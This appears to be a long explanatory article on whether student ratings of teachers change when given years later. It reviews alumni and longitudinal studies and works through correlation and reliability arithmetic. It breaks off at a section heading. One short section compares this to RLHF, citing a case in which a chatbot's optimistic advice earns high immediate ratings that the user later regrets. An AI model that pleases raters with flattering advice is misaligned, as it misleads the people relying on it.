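# Delayed, retrospective and alumni evaluations of teachers

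## Why would anyone ask students about a teacher years later?

A student evaluation of teaching is a questionnaire on which students rate a course and its teacher. Universities usually send it out in the last weeks of term, students usually answer anonymously, and the teacher later receives the average scores and written comments. Aloyo (2023), in *Why it is wrong to use student evaluations of professors*, says that at least 16,000 universities and colleges use such questionnaires. Ratings given at this point are end-of-term ratings. Retrospective ratings are given to the same teacher or course months or years after the course ended, and those from graduates are called alumni ratings. Studies from 1951 onward have mostly found that early and late ratings agree, although many people have expected the later ones to be different and better.

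### What the ratings are for

Student ratings of teachers go back to the 1920s, when the psychologists Herman Remmers at Purdue University and Edwin Guthrie at the University of Washington independently developed rating forms. According to Stroebe (2020), in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation*, they wanted to show teachers how students saw them, and intended the results only for the teacher. But Kulik (2001), in *Student Ratings*, gives two original purposes, helping teachers improve and helping administrators monitor them. About 29% of American colleges used the ratings to evaluate teaching in 1973, 68% in 1983 and 86% in 1993. By 2010, 94% of colleges in a survey reported by Inside Higher Ed used them in personnel decisions.

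A typical form lists statements that students mark on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A committee at Northeastern University in Boston printed a fairly ordinary draft form in its *Final report for Faculty Senate* (2026). Students report how often they attended and how many hours a week they worked. They then mark whether the syllabus was accurate and whether the instructor explained the grading and communicated ideas clearly, and they write a few lines on what the instructor did well and what could improve. Many forms also include an overall rating of the teacher, which Northeastern's faculty senate had voted to drop. SERC's *Current Sources of Evidence* (2025), a review of practice at twelve US institutions, found forms with 7 to 34 items. Ten of the twelve institutions gave staff no guidance on how to interpret the results. Aloyo points out that the forms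 typically contain no objective measure of what students learned.

Teachers use course evaluations as feedback. Tara Nummedal, who chairs the history department at Brown University, told The Brown Daily Herald that she relies on them to learn which assignments, readings and discussions worked (*For professors, course evaluations help improve teaching, inform future courses*, 2025). Andrew Foster, an economist at Brown, thinks they matter most in an instructor's first few years, when they are still learning the job.

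The same ratings also affect teachers' careers. Physics Today's *Reevaluating teacher evaluations in higher education* (2020) describes how department heads average them and compare one teacher with the rest of the department. For instructors outside the tenure track (the route to a permanent post), the ratings often determine whether a contract is renewed. The psychologist Daniel Willingham, who has sat on many promotion and tenure committees, told The Atlantic's *How Teacher Evaluations Broke the University* that ratings are one of the main ways, if not the main way, such committees judge teaching. Northeastern's rules require several independent kinds of evidence, but four of its units relied on student ratings alone for tenure and promotion, and eleven did so for annual merit reviews.

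These uses have different deadlines. A teacher who will repeat a course in January needs comments by December. A tenure committee meets years after the teacher's first classes ended, so it could, in principle, wait longer for students' evaluations.

### The case for waiting

Alan Jacobs (2011), a literary scholar, argued on his blog that students should evaluate a class at least one full semester after it ends, and preferably a year or more. He had just missed four class meetings because of illness, two weeks out of fourteen, and some students wrote on their evaluation forms that the class had hardly ever met. A couple of years earlier, students had complained that he gave them no guidance on their papers, although he had given each of them written comments on a proposal and a complete draft. Jacobs concluded that a minority of students use the form to share whatever they feel, and that some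 of those feelings are bad at the end of a long and stressful semester. He expected that waiting would reduce the number of replies, especially from graduates, but improve their quality.

His own example is less clear than he made it seem. A commenter on the post who had taken one of those classes suggested that students complained about missed meetings because they had enjoyed the course and wanted more of it. If so, the students were expressing a real regret clumsily, and waiting a year would have improved their wording more than their judgement. Another commenter, a teacher, described reminding students of all the ways the course could have been worse just before they filled in the form, and getting the best ratings of their career, though the teacher acknowledged that good teaching might have been the reason.

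Grades also affect how students feel about a course. Students usually rate a course before they see their final grade, but Stroebe notes that by then they have a good idea of what it will be. Students who expect good grades give higher ratings. The reason may be gratitude or resentment, or it may be that good teachers produce both more learning and happier students. The correlation alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

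Raghuveer Parthasarathy, a physicist at the University of Oregon, argued in *What if Teaching Evaluations Happened Later?*, an early 2018 newsletter item in The Chronicle of Higher Education, that students in the last week of term lack the context to judge some of what matters most. A year later, they could say how well a course had prepared them for later courses or for life, whether it had led them to explore something unplanned, and what they remembered from it. He thought this especially important in physics, where each course builds on the one before. Marsh, an educational psychologist who reviewed the research on ratings, describes a stronger version of this argument in *Students' Evaluations of University Teaching* (1984): some critics hold that students cannot recognise effective teaching at all until they have had to apply what they learned. Steven Garrett later drafted questions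 for former students that, he wrote in Physics Today's *Time the revelator*, nobody could answer in the last week of class.

Parthasarathy's favourite piece of evidence was a cashier at a food shop who chatted happily about his "Physics of Life" course two or three years after getting a D in it. But former students who dislike a professor do not usually start such conversations, and only a systematic survey would reach them too. The Chronicle's reporter knew of no institution that ran one in the way Parthasarathy had in mind.

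The usual objection is that students will remember nothing about the class after a semester or a year. Jacobs replied, "That would be something worth knowing." This is a good answer if the aim is to learn whether a course had a lasting effect, but a poor one if a committee wants to know whether the instructor returned work on time or explained the grading, because students forget such things about excellent teachers too. People can also keep using a method long after they have forgotten who taught it to them. Former students who have forgotten the class might answer from a vague general impression instead of leaving the form blank, so the ratings would look complete but contain less information.

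The philosopher Michael Scriven, whose objections Kulik summarises, thought alumni surveys nearly useless for judging teachers. Very few graduates reply. Those who do are describing how the teacher taught some years ago, and their ideas about what the next generation will need may be out of date. Jacobs had considered the low response acceptable because the replies were thoughtful. But if the people who reply differ from those who don't, the sample will be biased however thoughtful the replies are.

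### How to tell whether ratings changed

An invented example illustrates most of the statistics. Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz each teach one small class. Adams's four students rate the teaching 5, 5, 4 and 4. The mean of these ratings, 4.5, is Adams's class-average rating. Three years later, the same students rate the same teachers again. The table gives the class averages and two possible results.

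| | End of term | Three years later, case A | Three years later, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Baker | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Chen | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Diaz | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Mean of the four | 3.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Correlation with end of term | | +1 | 0 |

A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. In case A, everybody has become harsher by half a point, but the correlation is +1 because the teachers keep their order and the distances between them. In case B, the overall mean has not changed, but the correlation is zero, so a teacher's early rating would not help predict the late one. Stability is how closely ratings at one time match ratings at a later time. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, but case A shows that they need to check the means as well.

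Reliability is how far ratings reflect something that raters share, as opposed to chance or personal differences. A single student's rating has low reliability. Marsh reports that the ratings of any two students in the same class typically correlate only in the .20s. Averaging ratings raises reliability because individual differences partly cancel. If r is the correlation between two single raters, the standard formula for the reliability of an average over n raters is nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). With r at .23, the formula gives 1.15 / 1.92, or about .60, for five students, which matches Marsh's figure. Marsh's estimates for larger classes are .74 for 10 students, .90 for 25 and .95 for 50. The average from Adams's four students would have a reliability of only about .54, so a fair part of that 4.5 could be luck.

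Validity is separate from stability. A rating is valid to the extent that it measures what it is meant to measure, which here is good teaching. Suppose that Diaz's students do best in the next course because of Diaz's teaching. Then the end-of-term ratings rank the best teacher last, even in case A, where they are perfectly stable. Nobody has a flawless measure of good teaching to check ratings against. Even exam results can mislead, since a teacher can raise them by bullying students into neglecting their other courses. Researchers therefore compare ratings with several imperfect measures, and Kulik includes alumni judgements among them.

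Asking the same students twice, as in the table, is a longitudinal comparison. It takes years, and some students drop out of the study. A cross-sectional comparison is quicker. It would compare ratings from Adams's current students with ratings from graduates who took Adams's course three years ago, with both groups answering this month. Kulik considers this design weaker because the two groups did not experience the same teaching. Adams may have improved or switched textbooks since then, and any difference in ratings would combine the effects of such changes with the effects of time.

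### Three things a delay might supply

Jacobs and Parthasarathy both wanted to wait, but for different reasons that lead to different predictions. Parthasarathy mostly wanted outcome information, meaning what a rater learns later about how well the teaching served them. If students lack this information in the last week of term, late ratings should look something like case B. Some courses would prove more useful than they seemed and others less, so teachers' rankings would change, while the overall mean might rise or fall. The changes should also be largest among students who have used the material, such as those who took a second physics course, because time alone doesn't teach a student anything about the first one.

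Jacobs wanted students to have emotional distance from the course. They can gain it without using the material, and it should come within months. If exhaustion lowers every class's early ratings about equally, the late ratings will all be higher by a similar amount, the reverse of case A, and the correlation between early and late ratings will stay high. If disappointment over grades lowers the early ratings, strict graders should gain more than lenient ones, and the link between a student's grade and that student's rating should weaken. Warm feelings fade too, so a charming teacher's ratings might fall. Jonathan Sircy, an English professor who admires Jacobs's proposal but does not expect his own university to adopt it soon, gives an example of a student's feelings recovering in *Something Worth Knowing*, published in Christian Scholar's Review. His students write letters to themselves,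 which he returns a year later. One of them had struggled through his course in what she called the hardest year of her life, but a year later she enjoyed talking to new students about it. She was replying to her former professor under her own name, though, and might have been less warm on an anonymous form.

The remaining possibility is that graduates' standards have changed. America's *Offering review long after class ends* mentions in passing that what students value now may not be what they value later in life. A graduate may remember a demanding teacher's heavy reading and blunt comments exactly as before, but now care more about rigour and less about being entertained. Overall ratings would then change, while answers to factual questions, such as whether the instructor explained the grading, would stay the same. The change would probably build up over years, not months. If graduates'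 values all shift this way, ratings of demanding teachers as a group should rise. If their values shift in different directions, former classmates should agree with one another less than they did in the classroom, making the ratings less reliable.

### The same question about AI answers

Companies that build AI chatbots also have to decide when to ask for a rating. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train an AI model to produce answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: developers train a language model to respond to users' questions, use people's preferences between answers to train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part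 of a longer process of refinement, but it still depends on people's judgements, and people usually judge an answer before they have acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with a shopper who likes a chatbot's optimistic advice, rates it highly and later regrets the purchase. The shopper's first rating is immediate feedback, given during or just after the conversation. Hindsight feedback is a judgement the shopper gives after seeing the real or simulated results of following the advice. At first the shopper mainly lacks outcome information, as Parthasarathy's students do in the last week of term, but may need only a few days to get it.

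## Do graduates and current students agree about the same teachers?

Graduates and current students agree on the whole, most clearly about the best and worst teachers. The evidence comes mainly from cross-sectional comparisons, in which researchers correlate current students' and graduates' opinions of the same teachers. *Student Rating Myths Versus Research Facts from 1924 to 1998* (Aleamoni, 1999) explains why this design is so common. Students nearly always fill in rating forms anonymously, so researchers can seldom match a graduate's answers to the form that person filled in as a student. It is also hard to get a representative sample of people to answer twice.

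### Seventeen instructors and their former students

In 1951, Remmers, the Purdue psychologist who had developed one of the earliest rating forms, published a study with Drucker comparing current students' and alumni's ratings of 17 instructors on ten traits. The correlations for individual traits ranged from .40 to .68, and Remmers concluded that the two groups agreed substantially. Later accounts differ on how long ago the alumni had graduated. Aleamoni gives five to ten years, but Donaldson and Harvey, in *Library School Instructor Evaluation*, cite Remmers's 1963 summary, which puts it at ten.

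"Substantially" is generous for the lower correlations. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one list that the other can account for, here between 16% and 46%. The sample of 17 teachers is also small. By the usual approximation, a correlation of .40 among 17 cases has a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that would fit the data) from −.10 to .74. For .68, the interval is .30 to .87. The intervals overlap too much for these figures to show that alumni and students agree better about some traits than others.

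On the other hand, the design probably made agreement look weaker than it was. The comparison included only instructors who had taught long enough for both groups to have met them. If the worst teachers had left in the meantime, the remaining ones would have been more alike, and correlations tend to shrink when the teachers being rated differ less. The instructors could also have become better or worse over the years.

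### Centra's best and worst teachers

Centra (1973), in *The Relationship Between Student and Alumni Ratings of Teachers*, asked alumni from five graduating years of one college to name their best and worst teachers. He gave each teacher a net score, positive if "best" nominations outweighed "worst" ones, and for 23 teachers compared this score with the average rating from current students. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the teachers in the two lists, was .75. Centra republished the study in 1974 in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, and it became one of the standard citations on the subject.

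A net score doesn't show how many people had an opinion. A score of −4 could mean that a teacher divided people, with 40 admirers and 44 critics, or that hardly anybody thought of the teacher, with one admirer and five critics among hundreds of people who had no strong opinion.

With 23 teachers, a rank correlation of .75 means that a typical teacher stood nearly five places higher or lower with alumni than with students. The correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of teachers, d is the difference between a teacher's places in the two lists, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. For 23 teachers, n(n² − 1) is 12,144, so a correlation of .75 requires squared differences that add up to about 506, or 22 per teacher. The square root of 22 is 4.7, which gives the typical difference in places. A difference of that size would matter a good deal to a teacher in the middle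 of the list whose contract was up for renewal.

The same formula shows how much of the agreement could come from the highest- and lowest-ranked teachers. If students and alumni ranked the same four teachers at the top and the same four at the bottom, in the same order, but the alumni ranked the other 15 at random, the correlation would still be .72 on average, almost as high as Centra's .75. His teachers probably did not divide so neatly, but a correlation of .75 could arise whether or not graduates and students agreed about the teachers in the middle.

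Asking for nominations makes this problem worse. Alumni who name their best and worst teachers give no opinion on the rest, so a competent teacher whom everybody liked well enough may score close to zero, like one everybody has forgotten. Scores also depend on how many students a teacher had, because a superb teacher of small seminars can't collect dozens more "best" than "worst" nominations, as somebody who lectured to half the college can. Drucker and Remmers used scale ratings, which avoid both difficulties because every rater scores every teacher and the researcher can average the scores.

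Even so, disagreement about middling teachers need not mean that graduates had learned something new, because current students at the Drexel library school in Philadelphia also disagreed with one another from one class to the next. Donaldson and Harvey studied ratings of 243 class sections taught there by 84 instructors, all given by students just finishing the course. They scored each section by the percentage of marks that were "excellent" or "good". For instructors rated three or more times, the gap between the best and worst score averaged 25 percentage points. Yet only one instructor appeared among both the 25 highest and the 25 lowest scores.

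Kulik reports that Scriven thought alumni surveys almost useless for judging teachers, except possibly for choosing winners of "Distinguished (Elderly) Teacher Awards". Centra's result supports a similarly limited use. A college could use nominations to find its outstanding teachers, and perhaps its worst ones, but not to rank the rest.

### Graduates who knew the subject best

When Centra looked only at the judgments of graduates from a teacher's own department, their correlation with current students' ratings was somewhat lower than .75.

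This pattern would follow from the physicist Parthasarathy's argument for waiting, since a physics graduate has usually had more use for first-year physics than a historian has. If later experience changes people's opinions, it should change those of a department's own graduates most, and they should then agree less with current students.

There are more mundane explanations, however. A department's own graduates are a small share of all alumni, so each teacher's score from them rests on fewer nominations and is more affected by chance. They also knew the teacher in other ways, perhaps as an adviser or from an advanced seminar, while graduates of other departments had probably taken the kind of introductory course that draws current students from every department. Reputation may have contributed too, since graduates who took one course outside their subject may partly remember what people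 on campus said about the lecturer, and current students hear similar talk.

With so few teachers, even the difference is uncertain. The overall correlation of .75 has an approximate 95% interval of .49 to .89, so a somewhat lower figure could easily be due to chance. People who used the material may have changed their minds, but Centra's data come from one college and are far too imprecise to establish this.

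Centra concluded that student ratings are fairly permanent and partly reflect the long-term effects of teaching. His correlation is better evidence of permanence than of long-term effects, since graduates can keep admiring a teacher for the same reasons as before, whether or not the course proved useful.

### Graduating seniors, and an average of six studies

In 1977 the educational psychologist Marsh examined the classroom evaluations of teachers whom graduating seniors had named as the best or worst. In a later review, he counted this study and Centra's work as showing good agreement between former and current students.

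Seniors have finished the courses in question and taken others since, so they can say whether a first-year course prepared them for a third-year one. But they have not yet tried to use what they learned in a job, and some are looking back only a few months. The study is therefore a fair test of whether opinions last until the end of a degree, but it provides little evidence about whether they last through a career. It also compares only the best teachers with the worst, again leaving out those in the middle, so a questionnaire would pass even if it could only distinguish very good teachers from very bad ones.

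In 1989, Kenneth Feldman, a sociologist at Stony Brook who wrote many of the standard reviews of student ratings, combined the cross-sectional research. According to Kulik, he found six studies, with an average correlation of .69 between current students' and alumni's ratings. This means that each group's ratings account for about 48% of the variation in the other's. Kulik calls the correlation remarkably high, because a common rule of thumb in psychology treats .50 as large. But that rule also covers relationships between quite different things, such as a teacher's ratings and students' exam results. Researchers should expect a higher correlation when two groups rate the same teacher.

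Feldman (2007), in *Identifying Exemplary Teachers and Teaching*, went further and labelled as "untrue" the belief that students cannot judge teachers accurately until they have been away for several years. The belief was on Aleamoni's list of supposed myths, not all of which Feldman accepted as myths. He rejected this one because, he said, reviews of the research contained no evidence for it. That lack of evidence is a good reason to reject any claim that graduates generally reverse their opinions, but a weaker reason to deny that they revise some of them, because studies of about 20 teachers could easily miss a moderate change.

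### How much agreement was possible?

The remaining disagreement between graduates and current students is less striking when compared with the disagreement among current students. Marsh used ratings of 1,364 courses to compare the same teacher on different occasions. Overall instructor ratings from two classes correlated .72 when the teacher gave the same course twice, and .61 when the teacher gave two different courses. None of these students had years to reflect, and their ratings differed because the students, the occasions and sometimes the courses were different.

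Feldman's average of .69 for graduates lies between those two figures, and Centra's .75 is slightly above both. Judging by Marsh's numbers, a teacher's former students agree with current ones about as well as one current class agrees with the next. This is the best cross-sectional evidence that the passing of time itself adds little disagreement.

This depends on the benchmark, though. Aleamoni cites research in which repeated ratings of the same instructors and courses correlated .70 to .87, and other work in which ratings correlated .87 to .89 from one year to the next. Compared with those higher figures, .69 leaves some room for graduates to have changed their minds. Marsh's .72 may also be too low a ceiling for a survey like Centra's, because averaging ratings from alumni who took a teacher's courses in different years evens out chance differences between classes.

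Small numbers of raters could account for part of the gap. To estimate what a correlation would be without random error, researchers divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose that 25 current students and 10 graduates rated each teacher, and that graduates agree with one another as much as classmates do. On Marsh's estimates, the reliabilities would be .90 and .74. The square root of their product is about .82, and dividing .69 by that gives about .85. These group sizes are invented, but the two groups' underlying opinions could agree considerably more closely than a correlation of .69 between their average ratings suggests.

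### What a comparison of different people can miss

Teachers may have changed since the graduates took their classes. Marsh and Hocevar (1991) examined the ratings of 195 teachers whom students had evaluated continuously for 13 years, with an average of more than 30 sets of ratings per teacher. Marsh reports that the group's average hardly changed and that only a few individuals' ratings rose or fell steadily. The result for individuals matters more here, because the correlation between graduates' and current students' ratings would fall only if some teachers improved while others got worse.

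These may have been unusually steady teachers. Marsh notes that other research tends to find that teaching effectiveness declines with age and experience, and suggests that constant feedback may have protected this group from that decline. Drucker and Remmers's instructors could have changed more in the decade or so between the two groups of raters. Any such changes would normally reduce the correlation between alumni and students, so they are no reason to think the true agreement was lower than reported.

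Self-selection could distort the figures in either direction. If graduates who had loved or hated a teacher were more likely to reply to Centra's survey, their replies would have exaggerated the contrast between the extremes, where agreement is easiest to find. But the graduates who replied may also have been unusual, with different tastes from current students, which would have lowered the correlation. The survey also missed students who dropped out before graduating, including any whom a teacher had driven away.

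Some changes would barely affect a correlation even with perfect samples. Wachtel's review of the research describes a common expectation that graduates, having grown wiser over the years, will think differently of an instructor, particularly a demanding one. If one such teacher out of 23 rose from 20th place with students to 5th with alumni, and the 15 teachers overtaken each moved down one place, the rank correlation would still be .88, higher than any that Centra or Feldman reported. To find out whether graduates come to value demanding teachers, a researcher would have to identify those teachers beforehand and examine their ratings separately. Centra's nominations also could not show whether graduates had become harsher or kinder in general, because alumni who must name a best and a worst teacher will do so however much they liked their teachers overall.

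Average ratings can also stay the same while individual opinions change, for example if half of a teacher's former students grow fonder of the teacher and half grow less fond. A cross-sectional comparison cannot detect this, because each person answers only once. Overall and Marsh avoided the problem by surveying the same students again.

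## Do the same students change their ratings after several years?

Individual students often rated a teacher differently after several years, but the averages for whole classes changed much less. The main evidence is a longitudinal study described in *Long-term stability of students' evaluations* (Marsh and Overall, 1979) and *Students' evaluations of instruction* (Overall and Marsh, 1980). The same students rated their classes at the end of each course and again several years later, at least one year after graduating. Across 100 courses, the early and late class-average ratings correlated .83, and the median rating was nearly the same both times.

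### Judging the same weeks of teaching twice

Both ratings were of the same teacher in the same term, so a difference between them cannot reflect a change in the teacher, as it could in Centra's comparison of current students with alumni. Marsh and Hocevar (1991) point out in *Students' Evaluations of Teaching Effectiveness* that the result therefore concerns whether students keep their opinion of a piece of teaching. It does not measure whether the teacher goes on teaching equally well.

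The second rating also came late enough to test the claim that students cannot recognise good teaching until they have had to use what they learned, because by then they had finished their later courses and been out of the programme for at least a year. Marsh concluded that added perspective does not alter the ratings given at the end of a course. That conclusion is a reasonable summary of the class averages, but it is too strong for individual students, whose early and late ratings had a median correlation of only .59.

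To calculate that figure, the researchers had to match each student's two forms, so the students cannot have been completely anonymous. Students who know that somebody can link their answers may be more polite, perhaps both times, which could make the ratings look steadier than anonymous ones would.

Like Centra's survey, the study leaves out students who never graduated, and the graduates who replied may not have been typical. Marsh's 1984 review and 2007 chapter do not give the number of students in the study, the proportion who replied or the number of raters behind each class average. The number of raters matters most for interpreting the .83, because chance affects an average of seven ratings much more than an average of 25.

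### The first year after university

Firth published a paper on work experience and student ratings in 1979. According to Marsh, Firth asked students to rate their classes when they graduated, instead of at the end of each class, and again a year later. The two sets of ratings agreed well.

Firth's first ratings were already retrospective, since a graduating student who rated a first-year course was looking back several years. By then the student had long known the final grade and recovered from any lost sleep. If emotional distance improves people's judgement within months, as the literary scholar Alan Jacobs expected, most of the improvement would have happened before Firth's first questionnaire. Firth's comparison is better suited to showing the effect of the first year after university, when many graduates find out whether they can use what they learned. The graduates' opinions of their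 teachers do not seem to have changed greatly during that year, though one year is a small part of a career. Marsh reports good agreement without giving a correlation, so it is hard to know whether Firth's graduates were more or less consistent than the students in the 100 courses.

In 1981 Marsh and Overall published a related analysis of a programme in which every student had to take the same courses. This matters because students who choose their own courses tend to choose subjects they like, which makes it hard to separate the subject's effect from the teacher's. The students rated their instructors at the end of each course and again a year after leaving the programme. Both times, differences between instructors accounted for 5 to 10 times as much of the variation in ratings as differences between courses.

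The instructor still mattered far more than the course in the later ratings, which suggests that graduates did not mainly judge a course by how useful its content had turned out to be. If they had, the course should have mattered more, because everyone who took accounting and needed it at work, for example, would have come to value it, whoever had taught it. But the students were rating instructors, and a graduate can be grateful for knowing some accounting without thinking any better of the person who taught it.

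### Why classmates agree so little

In the longitudinal study, the ratings of two students in the same class generally correlated only in the .20s, both at the end of the course and years later. A student's end-of-course rating therefore predicted that student's own rating several years later much better than it predicted a classmate's rating given at the same time.

Studies commonly find low agreement between classmates. Feldman reviewed this research in *Consistency and Variability Among College Students in Rating Their Teachers and Courses* (1977), and Marsh and Overall wrote their 1979 paper as a note on his review. Most of the reliability estimates Feldman collected for a single rater were between .10 and .40. In 1927 Edwin Guthrie, a pioneer of rating forms, had students rank their instructors from that year and found a reliability of .26 for a single student's ranking. At Iowa State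 University in 1968, Menne randomly selected 15 students from each of 76 classes and found an average correlation of .34.

These figures do not mean that students rate teachers almost at random. Feldman explains that the coefficient most researchers use falls when ratings within a class differ more, but also when class averages differ less. At a college with only competent teachers, two classmates' ratings would correlate weakly even if they rarely differed by more than a point.

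A correlation also does not show how often two students give a teacher exactly the same rating, and Feldman found no research that measured this among college students.

Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between students. Feldman found evidence that ratings depend partly on how well a teacher suits the student. If a mathematician lectures very fast, for example, the best-prepared quarter of the class may find the lectures thrilling while the rest are lost by the second week. Each group describes its own experience correctly, and might describe it the same way five years later.

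Marsh uses this kind of lasting disagreement to explain why the same person's early and late ratings can correlate .59 when classmates' ratings correlate only in the .20s. An opinion peculiar to one student counts as error when researchers compare classmates, even if the student holds it for life, but as consistency when they compare that student's early and late ratings. Only passing influences, such as a headache or a tick in the wrong box, lower both correlations.

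Classmates agreed slightly more in their retrospective ratings than in their end-of-term ones. Marsh describes the agreement only as "somewhat higher", so the difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that former students' standards diverge. Agreement may have increased because students forget small private grievances and keep an overall impression that more of their classmates share.

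### The arithmetic of averaging

The Spearman-Brown formula is the standard formula for the reliability of an average. Psychologists also use it to predict how much more reliable adding questions will make a test. In ratings of teachers, each additional student works like an additional question.

The formula follows from splitting the variation in single ratings into two parts. Call the total 1, and let r be the correlation between two classmates. The part that classmates share is then r, and the part that they do not share is 1 − r. Averaging the ratings of n students leaves the shared part as it was, because it is the same for everyone in the class, but divides the unshared part by n. The reliability of the average is the shared part divided by the total that remains:

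r / (r + (1 − r)/n), which is the same as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For Menne's 15 students, with r at .34, the formula gives 5.1 / 5.76, or .89. For Guthrie's rankings, an average over 16.5 students has a reliability of .85. Researchers can also check the result without the formula by randomly splitting each class in half and comparing the two averages. The studies in Feldman's review that did this generally found reliabilities in the .70s, .80s and .90s, after adjusting for the smaller groups.

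The formula assumes that students rate independently. If half the class agrees on a rating beforehand, 25 forms contain less information than 25 separate opinions. The formula also treats anything that students share, including a bias, as reliable. If a whole class marks a teacher down for having a foreign accent, the average can be highly reliable and still unfair.

In Feldman's interpretation, a reliability of .90 means that if another group of similar students rated the same teachers, the two groups' averages should correlate about .90. Marsh describes the .83 correlation between early and late ratings in the longitudinal study as close to the reliability of the ratings. But the late ratings came from the same students, whose personal opinions affected both sets of ratings. They should agree with their own earlier averages better than a new group would, so reliability is too low a standard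 for judging whether they changed their minds.

### Shared views, personal views and noise

A higher standard requires splitting a rating into three parts instead of two. Marsh's estimate of the correlation between two classmates' ratings, .23, can represent the view the class shares. The same student's two ratings correlate .59, which includes both the shared view and any lasting personal view, so subtracting .23 leaves .36 for the personal view. The remaining .41 is noise that affects only one of the two ratings.

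| Part of a single rating | Share of the variation | Same for classmates? | Same years later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the class shares | .23 | Yes | Yes |
| Lasting personal view | .36 | No | Yes |
| Passing noise | .41 | No | No |

Now suppose that the class's shared view never changes, and the same n students rate the course twice. In the average, the shared view still contributes .23, the personal views contribute .36/n and the noise contributes .41/n. Only the shared and personal views carry over from the first rating to the second, so the expected correlation between the two class averages is:

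(.23 + .36/n) / (.23 + .77/n).

With one student, the expected correlation is .59, as it should be. With seven students it is .281 / .340, or .83, and with 25 it is .244 / .261, or .94. A correlation of .83 between class averages can therefore arise when the class's shared opinion has not changed, if only about seven students rated each class both times. If 25 did, .83 is lower than expected, and something about the shared opinion must have changed.

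We can also use the formula to calculate how large the change would have to be. If c is the correlation between the class's shared views at the two times, the first .23 in the formula becomes .23 × c. The last column of the next table gives the value of c that would produce the .83 that Overall and Marsh found.

| Students rating each class both times | Reliability of the average | Expected correlation if the shared view never changed | Correlation between old and new shared views needed to give .83 |
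|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | .68 | .83 | 1.00 |
| 10 | .75 | .87 | .95 |
| 15 | .82 | .90 | .91 |
| 25 | .88 | .94 | .88 |
| 50 | .94 | .97 | .85 |

Even with 50 raters per class, the old and new shared views would have correlated .85, and with any larger number the correlation would not fall below .83. On these assumptions, classes would have changed their collective opinions slightly or not at all, depending on how many raters there were. If learning how useful the courses were changed their ranking, as the physicist Raghuveer Parthasarathy's argument implies, most of the original order still remained.

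A correlation of .83 across 100 classes has an approximate 95% confidence interval of .76 to .88, or somewhat wider if the same students rated several of the classes. If the students' shared view had not changed at all, about 4 to 12 raters per class would give a correlation within that interval. The .94 expected for 25 raters is well above it.

The split is an assumption, because .23 is Marsh's estimate for ratings on his questionnaire in general, and for the longitudinal study he gives only "the .20s". The exact figure makes little difference. With no change of opinion, it takes eight raters to produce .83 if the shared view accounts for .20 of the variation, and six if it accounts for .28.

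A more serious problem is that the calculation treats all lasting personal tendencies alike. Some students give almost everybody a 5, while others consider a 3 high praise. These habits could last for decades, which would raise the .59 even though they show nothing about what a student thinks of a particular teacher. Researchers could separate habit from opinion by having each student rate several teachers and looking at how the student ranks them.

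The split also counts every difference between a student's two ratings as noise, including any real change of mind. To separate the two, a researcher would need a third rating, taken perhaps a week after the first, when students had learned nothing new about the course. If ratings a week apart correlated .75, only .25 of the variation would be noise, and the other .16 that the calculation counts as noise would be opinions that changed over the years. If ratings a week apart correlated .59, the same as ratings years apart, there would be no sign that individual students had changed their minds.

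### The same average can hide many changes of mind

Marsh and Hocevar distinguish the stability of averages over time from the stability of differences between individuals. The longitudinal study found both, but either can occur without the other, as in the invented ratings of Adams, Baker, Chen and Diaz. The median rating stayed nearly the same, so former students as a group did not become much harsher or kinder. The correlation of .83 means that classes with high early averages mostly had high later averages too.

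An unchanged median counts against Jacobs's idea that end-of-term exhaustion lowers ratings in general. But graduates might have forgiven their teachers for the exhaustion and, at about the same time, become harder to impress, so that the two changes cancelled out. Researchers would need ratings from several points in between to detect this.

Even with a correlation of .83, a class's rank can change enough to matter to its teacher. If someone ranked the 100 classes by their early averages and again by their late ones, a typical class would move about 17 places. Much of this could be noise, especially if each average came from only a few students. But a department head who treats 40th place as clearly better than 55th is relying on a difference that the same students might reverse when asked again.

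Neither the median nor the class averages can show whether individual students changed their minds. Suppose four students rate a teacher 5, 4, 3 and 2, and years later the same students, in the same order, rate the teacher 2, 3, 4 and 5. The class average is 3.5 both times, although every student changed their rating. If this happened in every class, the overall mean would stay the same and the earlier and later class averages would correlate perfectly.

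The correlation of .59 for individual students rules out anything so extreme, but their ratings could still change considerably. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the mean) of one point on a five-point scale, and that the overall mean stays the same. The typical difference between a student's early and late ratings is then the square root of 2 × .41, or about 0.9 points. If these differences are independent, they largely cancel when the ratings of 25 students are averaged. The average would typically change by only about 0.2 points, so a teacher who saw only the averages could miss the changes in individual ratings.

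The correlation of .59 also doesn't show how the changes were distributed among students. Every student's rating might have changed a little, or 59% of the students might have repeated their original rating exactly while the other 41% answered as if they had picked at random from all the ratings at the college. Both patterns can produce the same correlation, but in the second, the early ratings from that 41% would contain no information about their later ones.

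One reason researchers have paid little attention to this is that universities use student ratings to judge teachers. Marsh notes a clear consensus that the class average is therefore the right thing to analyse. Researchers have usually treated differences between students in a class as random error, partly because older statistical methods could analyse classes or individuals, but not both at once. With multilevel models, which can analyse both, researchers can now study which students differ from their classmates and why.

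In 1984, Marsh was surprised by how little systematic research there was on whether different groups within a class see the same teaching differently. For retrospective ratings, the obvious groups are students who went on to use the material and students who didn't. To find out whether the two groups' opinions had changed in different ways, researchers would have to ask former students what they had done since the course, then compare each group's earlier and later ratings.

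## What does change in later judgements?

Graduates seem to care more about whether a course was useful, and less about how well the instructor taught it, than they did as students. The evidence comes from small surveys and interviews, some of which asked people how their opinions had changed. Even if graduates' priorities change, their early and late ratings can still agree closely, as long as the more useful courses also tend to be better taught.

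### Career relevance in a business master's programme

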